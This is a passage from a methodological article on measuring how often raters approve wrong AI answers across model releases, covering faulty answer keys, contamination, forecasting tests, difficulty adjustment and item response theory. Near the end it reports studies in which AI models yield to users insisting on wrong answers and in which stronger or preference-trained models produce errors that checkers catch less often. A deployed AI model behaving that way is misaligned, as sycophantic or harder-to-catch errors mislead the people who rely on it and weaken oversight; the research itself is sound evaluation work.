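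Measured F stays within five points of its true value for the later release only if the set has no more than about three faulty keys in 1,000. In the audits described above, only two sets appeared to be that clean, both samples of 200 logic questions that Vendrow and colleagues checked. But experts need to review only the 78 or 79 answers marked wrong, not all 1,000. Researchers can then remove those that turn out to be right and recalculate F from the rest.

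The experts should review all of these answers, including those that raters rejected. If they reviewed only the approved ones, they would remove about 44 right answers but miss about five that raters had wrongly rejected, and F would be 34% instead of 40%. The experts also shouldn't know how raters voted or which release produced the answer. When they correct a key, researchers should rescore every release with the corrected key.

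Checking fewer answers saves money but misses more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked only the questions where at most one model's answer matched the answer key. It found that the key was wrong for two of 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. This method would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models had also given.

Such matches cause the opposite problem. If a model repeats the key's mistake, the study counts its wrong answer as right and leaves it out of F. The GPQA creator argues that once models score above the rate at which experts agree, further gains may come from predicting question writers' mistakes. At least one expert believed these wrong answers, so they are probably convincing, and leaving them out could make F too low. Reviewing a random sample of the answers marked right would show how common this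 is.

### Which sets are saturated?

A set is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it hardly distinguishes between them. Vals AI, a company that tests models, stopped adding new releases to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard for this reason. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, and 23 models scored above 91%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a score of 96.4% for a version of Gemini 4 that Epoch AI tested in October.

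A model that answers 96.4% of 198 questions correctly gets about seven wrong. *FindTheFlaws* excluded seven of the same 198 questions as unreliable because its experts disagreed with the question writers. These may not be the seven the model got wrong, but any overlap leaves fewer than seven genuine errors to rate. Even with seven genuine errors, the 95% interval on F would span more than 60 points.

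LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks, cites a higher estimate from Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If that is right, a model with only seven answers marked wrong must have matched the key on at least nine of the invalid questions, by luck, by making the same mistakes as the question writers, or by having seen the answers in training. The estimate may also be too high.

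GSM8K became saturated earlier. By the start of 2025, leading models scored about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting their results on it. Vendrow and colleagues still found genuine failures among the faulty questions. For example, several leading models of the time answered that "it" was the pen when told that someone had stirred coffee with a pen and that "it got full of ink". A saturated set can provide a few real errors, but seldom enough to measure F. It remains useful for older releases and for measuring T.

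HLE had the opposite problem when Zhai and colleagues tested it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in their main table, scored 40% with the original questions and 48% with the revised ones. That left hundreds of wrong answers, but the audits show that many of the original answer keys were unreliable. Those scores are from February 2026, and newer models probably get fewer questions wrong.

### Choosing questions that models fail

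Builders often keep a set difficult by testing candidate questions on current models and selecting those the models get wrong, as Phan and colleagues did for HLE. This produces plenty of wrong answers, but it also includes questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and only the questions a model appears to fail are selected. If the model is right 80% of the time, it fails 190 of the 950 sound questions and appears to fail all 50 faulty ones. Of the 240 selected questions, 21% have wrong keys, up from 5% in the original pool. If the model is right 95% of the time, more than half of the selected questions have wrong keys. Better models therefore make this kind of selection less reliable unless experts recheck the selected questions.

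For a medical dataset in *FindTheFlaws*, researchers chose 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, mostly because models had failed them. Experts doubted the listed answers to 97 of these questions (30%).

Selecting questions that a model failed also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two releases are each right on 80% of the original pool but make unrelated mistakes. On questions chosen because release 1 failed them, release 1 scores zero and release 2 scores 80%. If raters approve 90% of correct answers (T = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (F = 0.4) for both releases, the gap between approval and correctness is +40 points for release 1 and zero for release 2. The gap appears to have closed, although it is zero for both releases on the original pool.

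The difference would be smaller in practice because models share many errors. Release 1 might also answer some of the questions correctly on a second attempt, since some failures are due to chance. But the bias is always in the same direction, so a model that helped select the questions should not be in the comparison. Models from outside the series can select them instead, or builders can choose questions that people find hard, as GPQA's builders did. A random sample of unselected questions is also worth keeping, to measure how much selection has changed the results.

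### Adding and retiring questions

Each round needs some new questions, and computers can write many of them. *VeRA* (2026) uses programs that generate new variants of mathematics problems and calculate their answers. Experts audited 220 variants of ordinary difficulty and found no errors. Harder variants were less reliable. Of 2,299 candidates, 1,733 passed the first audit, so about a quarter would have been faulty without the experts' work. Another 454 passed after repair.

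The audit of ordinary variants found no errors, but it is still not quite enough for measuring F. *VeRA* treats the 209 newly generated items in the audit as independent and puts the upper bound on their error rate at 1.4%. In the earlier example, if the error rate were that high, a release that is 97% correct would have a measured F of 56% when its true F is 40%. Experts would have to check almost 900 independent items without finding an error to be confident that no more than about three answer keys in 1,000 were wrong.

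New professional exams are another source. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams. Human reviewers caught errors from the software that extracted the questions, such as treating a list of conditions as the answer options or copying "continued on the next page" into a question. Builders can also use questions about events that haven't happened yet, because no model can have seen the answers.

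Retiring questions that every release answers correctly saves raters' time. It doesn't affect F, the approval rate for wrong answers, because those questions produced none, but it does change the gap between approval and correctness. Suppose a release answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers (T = 0.9) and 40% of its wrong ones (F = 0.4). If researchers retire 800 questions it answered correctly, its correctness rate falls from 95% to 75% and its gap moves from −7.5 points to +2.5, with no change in its answers or the raters' judgment. Researchers therefore have to recalculate every release's gap on the same remaining questions. They should also occasionally test new releases on a sample of retired questions, because a later model may get some of them wrong.

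### Keeping some questions secret

Models may have seen public questions or their answers during training, which is called *contamination*. It raises the correctness rate without making a model better at similar questions, and it can teach the model mistakes in the answer key. Phan and colleagues kept some of HLE's questions private to detect this. If a model does much better on public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation.

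Test questions are hard to keep secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath, but OpenAI, which funded the set, has exclusive access to a subset. Testing a model through its developer's servers also sends the questions to that developer. Raters see the questions too, and a rater who pastes one into a chatbot may pass it on to another company. The secret portion of a test set should therefore include reserve questions that no model or rater has seen, with a few released in each round.

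Secrecy also makes it harder to find errors. Outsiders could audit HLE because most of it was public, but not FrontierMath's private problems. Builders could give independent experts access under a confidentiality agreement, or publish questions when they retire them so that others can check the earlier results.

A test can sometimes rely on the dates when answers became public instead of keeping the answers secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 mathematical conjectures that had no known proof as of August 2026. Once someone proves a conjecture, models trained later may learn the proof, so Epoch AI suggests removing conjectures resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This avoids one kind of contamination, but the set shrinks with every proof.

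### Overlapping old and new questions

If researchers replaced all the questions, they couldn't tell whether a change in F came from the release or from the new questions. Each round should therefore keep some questions from the previous one, which also lets researchers use statistical methods to put old and new questions on a common scale. As with stored answers, researchers should choose the retained questions at random, regardless of how raters judged the answers to them.

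Older releases should answer the new questions as well, but developers may have withdrawn them by then. While each release is still available, researchers can have it answer enough reserve questions for several rounds and store the answers without paying anyone to rate them. This exposes the reserve questions to the developer earlier, unless researchers can run the model on their own computers.

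## Can questions settled by later events test new models fairly?

Secret questions can leak, but a model can't have trained on the outcome of an event that happens after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. Questions about such events therefore don't need to be kept secret. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), which tested AI forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup, calls contamination a "category error" in this setting, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model is asked.

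Researchers can ask models for a forecast and have people rate it before anyone knows the outcome, or they can wait until the event has happened and ask a factual question about it, using models whose training ended earlier. Nobody can look up the answer to a forecast question when the ratings are made. A factual question already has a definite answer, but raters may remember it from the news, and a model with a search tool may look it up.

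### Rating a forecast before the outcome

A study of forecasts could work as follows:

1. Researchers write questions with a closing date and exact rules for deciding the outcome. Every release answers on the same day, giving a probability and its reasons.
2. Raters estimate the probability themselves. They then read one release's answer, record whether they accept its prediction, and estimate the probability again.
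3. Researchers lock the forecasts and the ratings before the outcome.
4. After the event, they score both the model and the raters.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a way to lock forecasts. Each AI system submits a code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number. The code doesn't reveal the forecasts, but anyone can later check that they match it. Researchers could lock human ratings the same way. Raters also shouldn't see one another's estimates. The forecasting website Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from competing AI systems to prevent copying.

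Yes-or-no approval is misleading for forecasts. Suppose a model identifies 100 events that are each 70% likely and predicts that all of them will happen. A rater with perfect judgment would accept every prediction, and about 30 would fail. F would be 100% and the gap would be about 30 points, although neither the model nor the rater had made a mistake. If the rater instead gave each prediction a 70% chance, average confidence would roughly match the share that came true, and the gap would be close to zero.

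### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. A rater first estimates the chance at 60%, then raises it to 75% after reading the model's reasons.

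| | Probability | Score if the bank cuts | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Rater, before reading | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Rater, after reading | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

If the bank doesn't cut, reading the answer will have made the rater's score 0.20 worse. That alone doesn't show that the model misled the rater. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is uncertainty that nobody could have removed. Moving from 60% to 75% improves the expected score whenever q is above 67.5%. If q is 70%, the move is therefore an improvement, but the bank will still not cut three times in ten.

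### How many outcomes are enough?

One outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Researchers need many such forecasts to see whether about 70% of the events happen. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten points off. When the true probabilities are near 50%, the worse forecaster still gets the better score 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% over 400. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that researchers need about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 advantage over a prediction market, and about four times as many to detect a 0.01 advantage.

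Scores on a small set of questions can depend heavily on a single result. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the Polymarket prediction market. Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win would have changed them to 0.108 and 0.130, moving each by more than the original difference between them. Elections on the same day are also likely to share a national swing, which makes 16 races less informative than 16 unrelated events.

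Two releases often predict the same thing. The four models in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) chose the same most likely result in 92% of the 104 matches and differed in only about eight. This agreement makes it hard to tell which model is more accurate, but it helps with measuring a change in the gap between approval and correctness. If randomly assigned raters are ten points more confident in release 2 on questions where both releases predict the same outcome, the gap on those questions has widened by ten points, whatever happens. Researchers would need the outcomes only to find out whether the extra confidence was justified.

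### Live forecasting tests in 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from data such as share prices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison with current systems relies on extrapolation.

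Early rankings can change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April. By July 17, AI submissions ranked above superforecasters on that leaderboard.

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. None of the 527 tested by August had reliably beaten it, once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A model could therefore score well by copying the price and inventing persuasive reasons for it. Raters who approved would be accepting a good forecast, but we couldn't tell from their approval whether the reasons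 were sound.

Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The AI team had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The professionals serve as a reference because harder or easier questions affect them and the AI systems equally, although the professionals' skill could change between seasons.

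These results show how accurate the forecasts are, but they don't include people's verdicts on the models' reasons. *AI-augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI advice changes people's forecasts. Participants used one of two AI assistants, one designed to give high-quality advice and the other to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events usually happen. With either assistant, people were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group that used a weaker model offering no specific forecasts. Without one question that had an outsized effect, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Even the flawed advice helped on average, but the average improvement doesn't show how often people accepted a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

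A design from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) could help fill this gap. Human or AI persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz, and both sides could earn money. For each unresolved event, researchers could randomly assign a model to argue that it will or won't happen. If the model moved raters equally far in both directions, its arguments would be persuasive regardless of the truth. However, this would measure how persuasive a model is when told to persuade, and its ordinary answers may affect raters differently.

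### Facts from after the cutoff

Models know very little about events after their cutoff. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026. Without any document to read, the models answered between 1.3% and 10% of them correctly. They were told to abstain when they didn't know, so such a test may produce many non-answers and few convincing errors.

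Giving the models documents produces more answers, but the test then largely measures how they use the documents. Lai and Huang gave each model a passage that supported a false answer and told it to use its own knowledge as well. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of 1,827 questions about events from before the cutoffs and on 92.0% of questions about the later events. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 33.9% to 80.5%. The two sets differ in topic and difficulty, which may explain part of the rise, but a model that knows nothing about an event also has little reason to doubt a false account of it. A release with a later cutoff could therefore make fewer such errors without judging evidence any better.

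Instructions also affect how often a model adopts false answers. When Lai and Huang told o4-mini to check the passage but treat it as the main source, the model adopted 87.0% of the false answers about older events. Researchers have to give every release the same documents and instructions, or they may mistake a change in the prompt for a change in the model. FutureBench used no human raters, so it doesn't show how many of these false answers people would have approved.

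A question tied to a recent event can still be about an older fact. One question, attached to an event in April 2026, asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Cutoffs can also be unclear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's documentation lists a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 but public training data through November, the first month of the later set. Leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first event would reduce the risk of overlap. First asking each question without a document would show which ones the model can already answer.

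### Disputed outcomes, leaks and delays

Some questions turn out to have no clear answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and determine their outcomes. An expert who checked 100 of them decided three should be cancelled, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection it relied on. The agents had missed two of those cancellations and recorded the wrong outcome for two other questions. Two wrong outcomes in 100 may be acceptable for ranking forecasters, but that rate is far above the three faulty answers in 1,000 at which F is still reliable for a model that is 97% correct. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance.

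Waiting for outcomes is slow, so some researchers test models on past events and try to hide everything published since. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) warns that today's web can leak the answers, and describes a filter that blocks later or revealing pages. Limiting a search by date isn't enough, because search engines sometimes date pages wrongly. In one system covered by *AI forecasting in 2026*, leaks affected 1.65% of search results. That share is small, but a model may read many results for each question and needs only one that contains the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that nobody knows how closely these replayed tests agree with live ones. In live tests, searches can't reveal an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but fabricated web pages can still mislead the model.

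ForecastBench takes 50 days to place a new system on its main leaderboard. Researchers who want results before the next release have to choose events that resolve soon, which limits the topics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises live tests for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. People who ask a chatbot about a career or a government policy often want to know what would happen over several years, or under a choice nobody has made yet. Such "if" questions have no outcome to score when the condition never comes true, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the types on which AI forecasting still needs testing.

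### Clean questions expire

A question can compare models fairly only if none of them trained on its outcome. Suppose release 1's training data end in December 2025, and researchers test it on events from the first half of 2026. If release 2's training data run to June 2026, they may include those outcomes, and its higher correctness rate could come from recall. Both releases therefore have to answer questions about events after June 2026, and raters have to judge both sets of answers.

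Release 1's knowledge is then six months more out of date, which can affect approval as well as correctness. Suppose half of its wrong answers are plainly outdated, such as naming a minister who has since resigned, and raters reject all of these but approve 40% of the rest. F is then 20%. If release 2 makes no outdated errors and raters approve 40% of its wrong answers, F doubles even though release 2 argues no more persuasively than release 1.

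Release dates are a poor guide to this difference. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 mini in April 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but Lai and Huang list the models' knowledge cutoffs as June and September 2024, only three months apart. Studies should report the cutoff of every release and, where possible, compare releases with similar cutoffs.

Giving both releases the same stored information also reduces the difference. Bosse and colleagues saved web research on each question in October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released later, could then forecast from GPT-5's research, with a prompt that gave the research date as the current date. The comparison is fair only if the newer model's training ended before the outcomes, and it doesn't remove differences in background knowledge. If F rises when the releases rely on memory but stays level when they read the same documents, stale knowledge is a likely explanation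 for the rise.

Adjusting scores statistically is a weaker substitute for asking everyone the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* adjusted scores for difficulty because the original superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. Someone who always forecasts the historical chance of rain would score 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, without being any more skilled in the drier place.

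## Are the answers more convincing, or are the questions harder?

The false approval rate, F, can rise because a new release gives more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. It can also rise because the wrong answers now concern harder questions, which raters may judge less well. Researchers add harder questions to their sets for newer models so that there are still errors to rate. Even on a fixed set, a better model stops failing the easy questions, so most of its remaining errors are on the hard ones.

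In this invented example, a set has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model release produced them. They approve 90% of right answers.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong answers approved | 44 of 100 | 28 of 50 |
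| False approval rate, F | 44% | 56% |

F rises from 44% to 56% although no answer has become more convincing. The gap between approval and correctness falls from 17 points to 6.5, but it would have fallen to 3.5 if F had not risen.

Now suppose the researchers replace the easy questions with 100 more hard ones and test only release 2 on the new set. It gets 90 of the 200 questions wrong, F is 60%, and the gap is 21.5 points. The gap seems to have widened from release 1's original 17 points, even though release 2 is better at both kinds of question and the raters judge exactly as before.

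Difficulty distorts F only if raters accept more wrong answers to hard questions. The comparison of 32 released models by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suggests that they do on some tasks, such as addition. Researchers should check whether this happens with their own questions before correcting for difficulty.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

The simplest remedy is to report F separately for easy and hard questions. In the example, F is 20% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones in both releases. Researchers who want a single figure can give the groups the same weights for every release. In the example, equal weights give an F of 40% for both releases.

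This assumes that the questions within a group are about equally hard. Suppose raters approve 50% of wrong answers to moderately hard questions and 70% of wrong answers to very hard ones. If a better model makes a larger share of its errors on the very hard questions, F for the hard group will rise even though those two rates haven't changed. Finer groups reduce this problem but contain fewer errors. Release 2 already has only five errors on easy questions. If raters approve one of them, the 95% Wilson interval on F runs from 4% to 62%.

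Researchers also have to decide which questions are hard without using the releases under test. If they call a question hard whenever release 2 fails it, every error release 2 makes will be on a hard question. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across 15 models, each trying the problem 64 times. A study of two releases could use the same method with models from outside the comparison.

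However, different questions are hard for models and for people. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while models were 98% accurate on the mathematical prompts and 83% accurate on the visual ones. People and models answered different sets of prompts, so only the order of the categories can be compared, and that order was reversed. Grouping questions by models' scores could therefore mix questions that people find easy to judge with ones they find hard.

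### Matched errors

Matched errors are wrong answers to the same questions, so comparing them doesn't require a difficulty scale. In the example, if release 1 also failed all 50 questions that release 2 failed, raters would approve 28 of the 50 wrong answers from each release. F would be 56% for both, and the apparent rise would disappear.

To get enough of these pairs, Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions in each setting from those that both versions got right or both got wrong, with equal numbers of each. They drew the other 50 from questions that only one version got right, then reweighted the ratings to estimate approval and correctness on ordinary questions.

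The number of matched errors can't exceed the number of errors the better release makes. If that release gets 98% of 1,000 questions right, at most 20 errors can be matched, which gives an interval of about ±22 points on an F of 50%. A series of releases leaves even fewer, because only questions that every release fails can be used throughout. Researchers could instead match each release with the next, but each comparison would then use different questions. Adding up the changes would assume that F had risen equally on all of them.

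Successive releases may share more errors than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer substantially more often if they were accurate models or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, and that differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. When two releases give the same wrong answer, only their explanations differ, as in the reading task used by Wen and colleagues.

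But matched errors may not represent a release's other errors. They leave out every question that only one release failed, so they can miss new kinds of mistakes that the later release makes. Because the matched questions were selected because models failed them, they are also more likely than average to have faulty answer keys.

Two wrong answers to the same question may also differ in how wrong they are. Asked when a treaty was signed, one release might be off by a century and another by a year. Raters would probably accept the closer date more often, even if neither release gave an explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that some wrong answers are closer to correct and that more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

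In one pair of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues describe, the earlier version's program passed none of the dataset's tests and the later version's passed 27%. In another pair, the later version's program passed fewer tests than the earlier one's. A rise in F on matched errors can therefore mean that a model has become more persuasive or that its mistakes have become smaller. To tell these apart, specialists could grade how serious each mistake is without knowing which version made it, and researchers could then compare only pairs whose mistakes got similar grades. Alternatively, researchers could use only pairs with identical wrong answers.

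### Testing both releases on both question sets

When researchers change the questions, they can have both releases answer both the old set and the new one. For the example, this gives:

| | Old set: F | Old set: gap | New set: F | New set: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 44% | +17 | 60% | +32 |
| Release 2 | 56% | +6.5 | 60% | +21.5 |

The gap narrowed by 10.5 points from release 1 to release 2 on each question set. A study that tested release 1 only on the old set and release 2 only on the new one would instead report that the gap had widened by 4.5 points. Comparing the rows separates the effect of the release from the effect of the new questions.

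This design removes the effect of changing the questions, but better models still fail mainly on the harder ones. F still rises by 12 points on the old set because release 2 makes so few errors on easy questions. Researchers can correct for this by using matched errors or difficulty groups within each set. The design also assumes that neither release had an unfair advantage on one of the sets. If release 2 had seen the old questions in training, it would make fewer errors on them, and those errors might differ from its errors on unfamiliar questions.

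Testing everything twice is expensive, so researchers may repeat only some items, called anchors. Having raters judge stored answers again only reveals changes in the raters, so researchers also need both releases to answer some of the same questions afresh. These shared questions connect the old and new sets, but using them to adjust the other results assumes that the other questions were affected equally. Better models also make fewer mistakes on them, so anchor questions that worked for three releases may produce almost no errors from the fourth.

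### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) generalises the idea of shared questions. Exam designers use it to compare people who have taken different tests. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how it applies to AI, with models in place of exam candidates. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

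P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

The formula has the same form as the one for preference votes, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A second version multiplies θ − b by the question's *discrimination*, a, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

As with Arena's ratings, only differences matter, so two tests analysed separately have different zero points. Shared questions can align them. With the Rasch model, this works as follows:

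1. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties separately for each round.
2. They compare the estimates for the shared questions. If these have an average difficulty of 0.5 in the first round and −0.3 in the second, the second scale is 0.8 units too low.
3. They add 0.8 to every ability and difficulty from the second round. A release with an ability of 1.0 in that round then has an ability of 1.8 on the first round's scale.
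4. They look for shared questions that don't fit. If one question has become much easier relative to the others, the newer models may have seen it in training, and researchers should not use it to link the tests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope that describes how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, and the paper leaves out any model with scores on three or fewer. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4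 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. This is a particular problem for a study of new releases, which relies on recent questions.

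Individual questions are harder to place on such a scale than whole benchmarks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than estimates from large groups of human test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative about a model whose ability is close to the question's difficulty. In the Rasch model, the information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer, so a question with a 50% chance is about five times as informative as one with a 95% chance. Shared questions that are too easy for a new release therefore link the tests poorly.

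Even a perfect scale of this kind describes only how often models are right. To study approval, researchers can apply IRT to the raters' verdicts on wrong answers:

P(approve) = 1/(1 + e^−(h + v − s))

Here h is how hard errors on the question are to catch, v is how convincing the release's errors are beyond that, and s is the rater's ability to catch errors. In the earlier example, v would be the same for both releases. If release 2's v were 0.5 higher, F would rise from 20% to 29% on easy questions and from 60% to 71% on hard ones.

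This model uses all the wrong answers, including unmatched ones, but it assumes that a release is equally convincing on every question after accounting for h. If a release has become more persuasive only in medicine, a single v will understate the change in medicine and overstate it elsewhere. Researchers still need ratings of right answers to distinguish skilled raters from strict ones.

### Hard to answer and hard to check

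How hard a question is to answer can differ greatly from how hard an answer is to check. Solving a Sudoku, for example, takes much longer than checking a completed grid. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that questions that were easy to answer were generally also easy to check. But relative to how well the models solved the problems, they were better at checking answers in Sudoku, logic and mathematics than answers that depended on recalling facts. Checking a recalled fact requires much the same knowledge as answering the question.

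Checking can also be harder than answering. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a solver needs only one correct answer, whereas a checker may have to judge a borderline one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), however, models checked the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and their verdicts were right more often than the steps were. This is a low standard, since a model that accepted every step would already match the steps' accuracy.

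How hard an answer is to check depends on the particular wrong answer as well as the question. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, used logic puzzles that ask, for example, which pet the Dane owns. One clue may rule out the dog, while ruling out another wrong answer may require combining a dozen. For each wrong answer, a computer program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to refute it. The researchers then wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzle that differed in how hard the wrong answer was to refute.

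The experiment used these questions to test whether eight AI models would give in when a user insisted on the wrong answer. The models ended up accepting it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 clues were needed. Two of the models were also tested with maximum reasoning and never gave in on a puzzle, so the effect depends on how much work the checker can do. The experiment had no human raters, but the puzzles could be given to people.

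Yang and colleagues also used systems of equations with four, six or eight unknowns. More unknowns make a system harder to solve, but substituting a wrong solution into a single equation can still expose it. Researchers could use these systems to make answering harder while keeping checking easy, and use the paired puzzles to make checking harder without changing the puzzle.

For most questions, no program can count the steps needed to refute an answer. Researchers can instead collect several wrong answers to each question, since any one of them may be unusually easy to refute. A separate group of raters judges these answers without seeing explanations, and the share they approve measures how hard the question is to check. The wrong answers come from people or from models outside the comparison, so this measure can't rise merely because the tested releases write more persuasively.

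Another measure would be to plant the same kind of error in a worked solution to every question. The kind of error has to stay the same because some kinds are much harder to notice than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted contradictions, invented facts and omissions in chains of reasoning, and both people and models had the most trouble with omissions. The instructions also affect how many errors are found. AI judges found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for, and they wrongly objected to the same share of sound reasoning with both prompts. Both measures assume that if the substitute errors on a question are hard to catch, the releases' own errors on it are too.

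### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to catch?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared models on the same problems, but with AI checkers instead of people. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o solved the problems and checked one another's solutions. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. To compare how well the checkers caught errors, the researchers kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts, then sampled one wrong solution from each model for each problem.

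Nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of the errors when the solutions came from stronger models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's, so the false approval rate F rose from 32% to 83%.

Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on whether ordinary checkers caught errors, though two checkers that reasoned at length caught more errors on easier problems. Harder problems mainly made checkers reject more right answers, often because they solved the problem themselves and got it wrong. If people behave the same way, harder questions will lower T, the share of right answers they approve, and the gap may shrink.

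The researchers attribute the trend to how the errors looked. Stronger models less often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or failed to give a final answer. Part of the rise in F may therefore have come from fewer missing answers, as with the older released models.

The selection may also have exaggerated the trend in two ways. A strong model might get a problem wrong once in 64 attempts and a weak one 60 times, so the comparison is between the strong model's rare mistakes and the weak model's typical ones. Problems that even strong models seem to get wrong are also more likely to have incorrect answer keys, which could affect the 600 mathematics problems taken from GSM8K.

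Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar pattern with a different control. AI judges rated each answer first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how often reading the explanation helped the judges catch an error they had missed without it. For Tulu 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics, the judges caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preference votes and 60% afterwards. The model also became more accurate during training, so its later errors may have differed in other ways.

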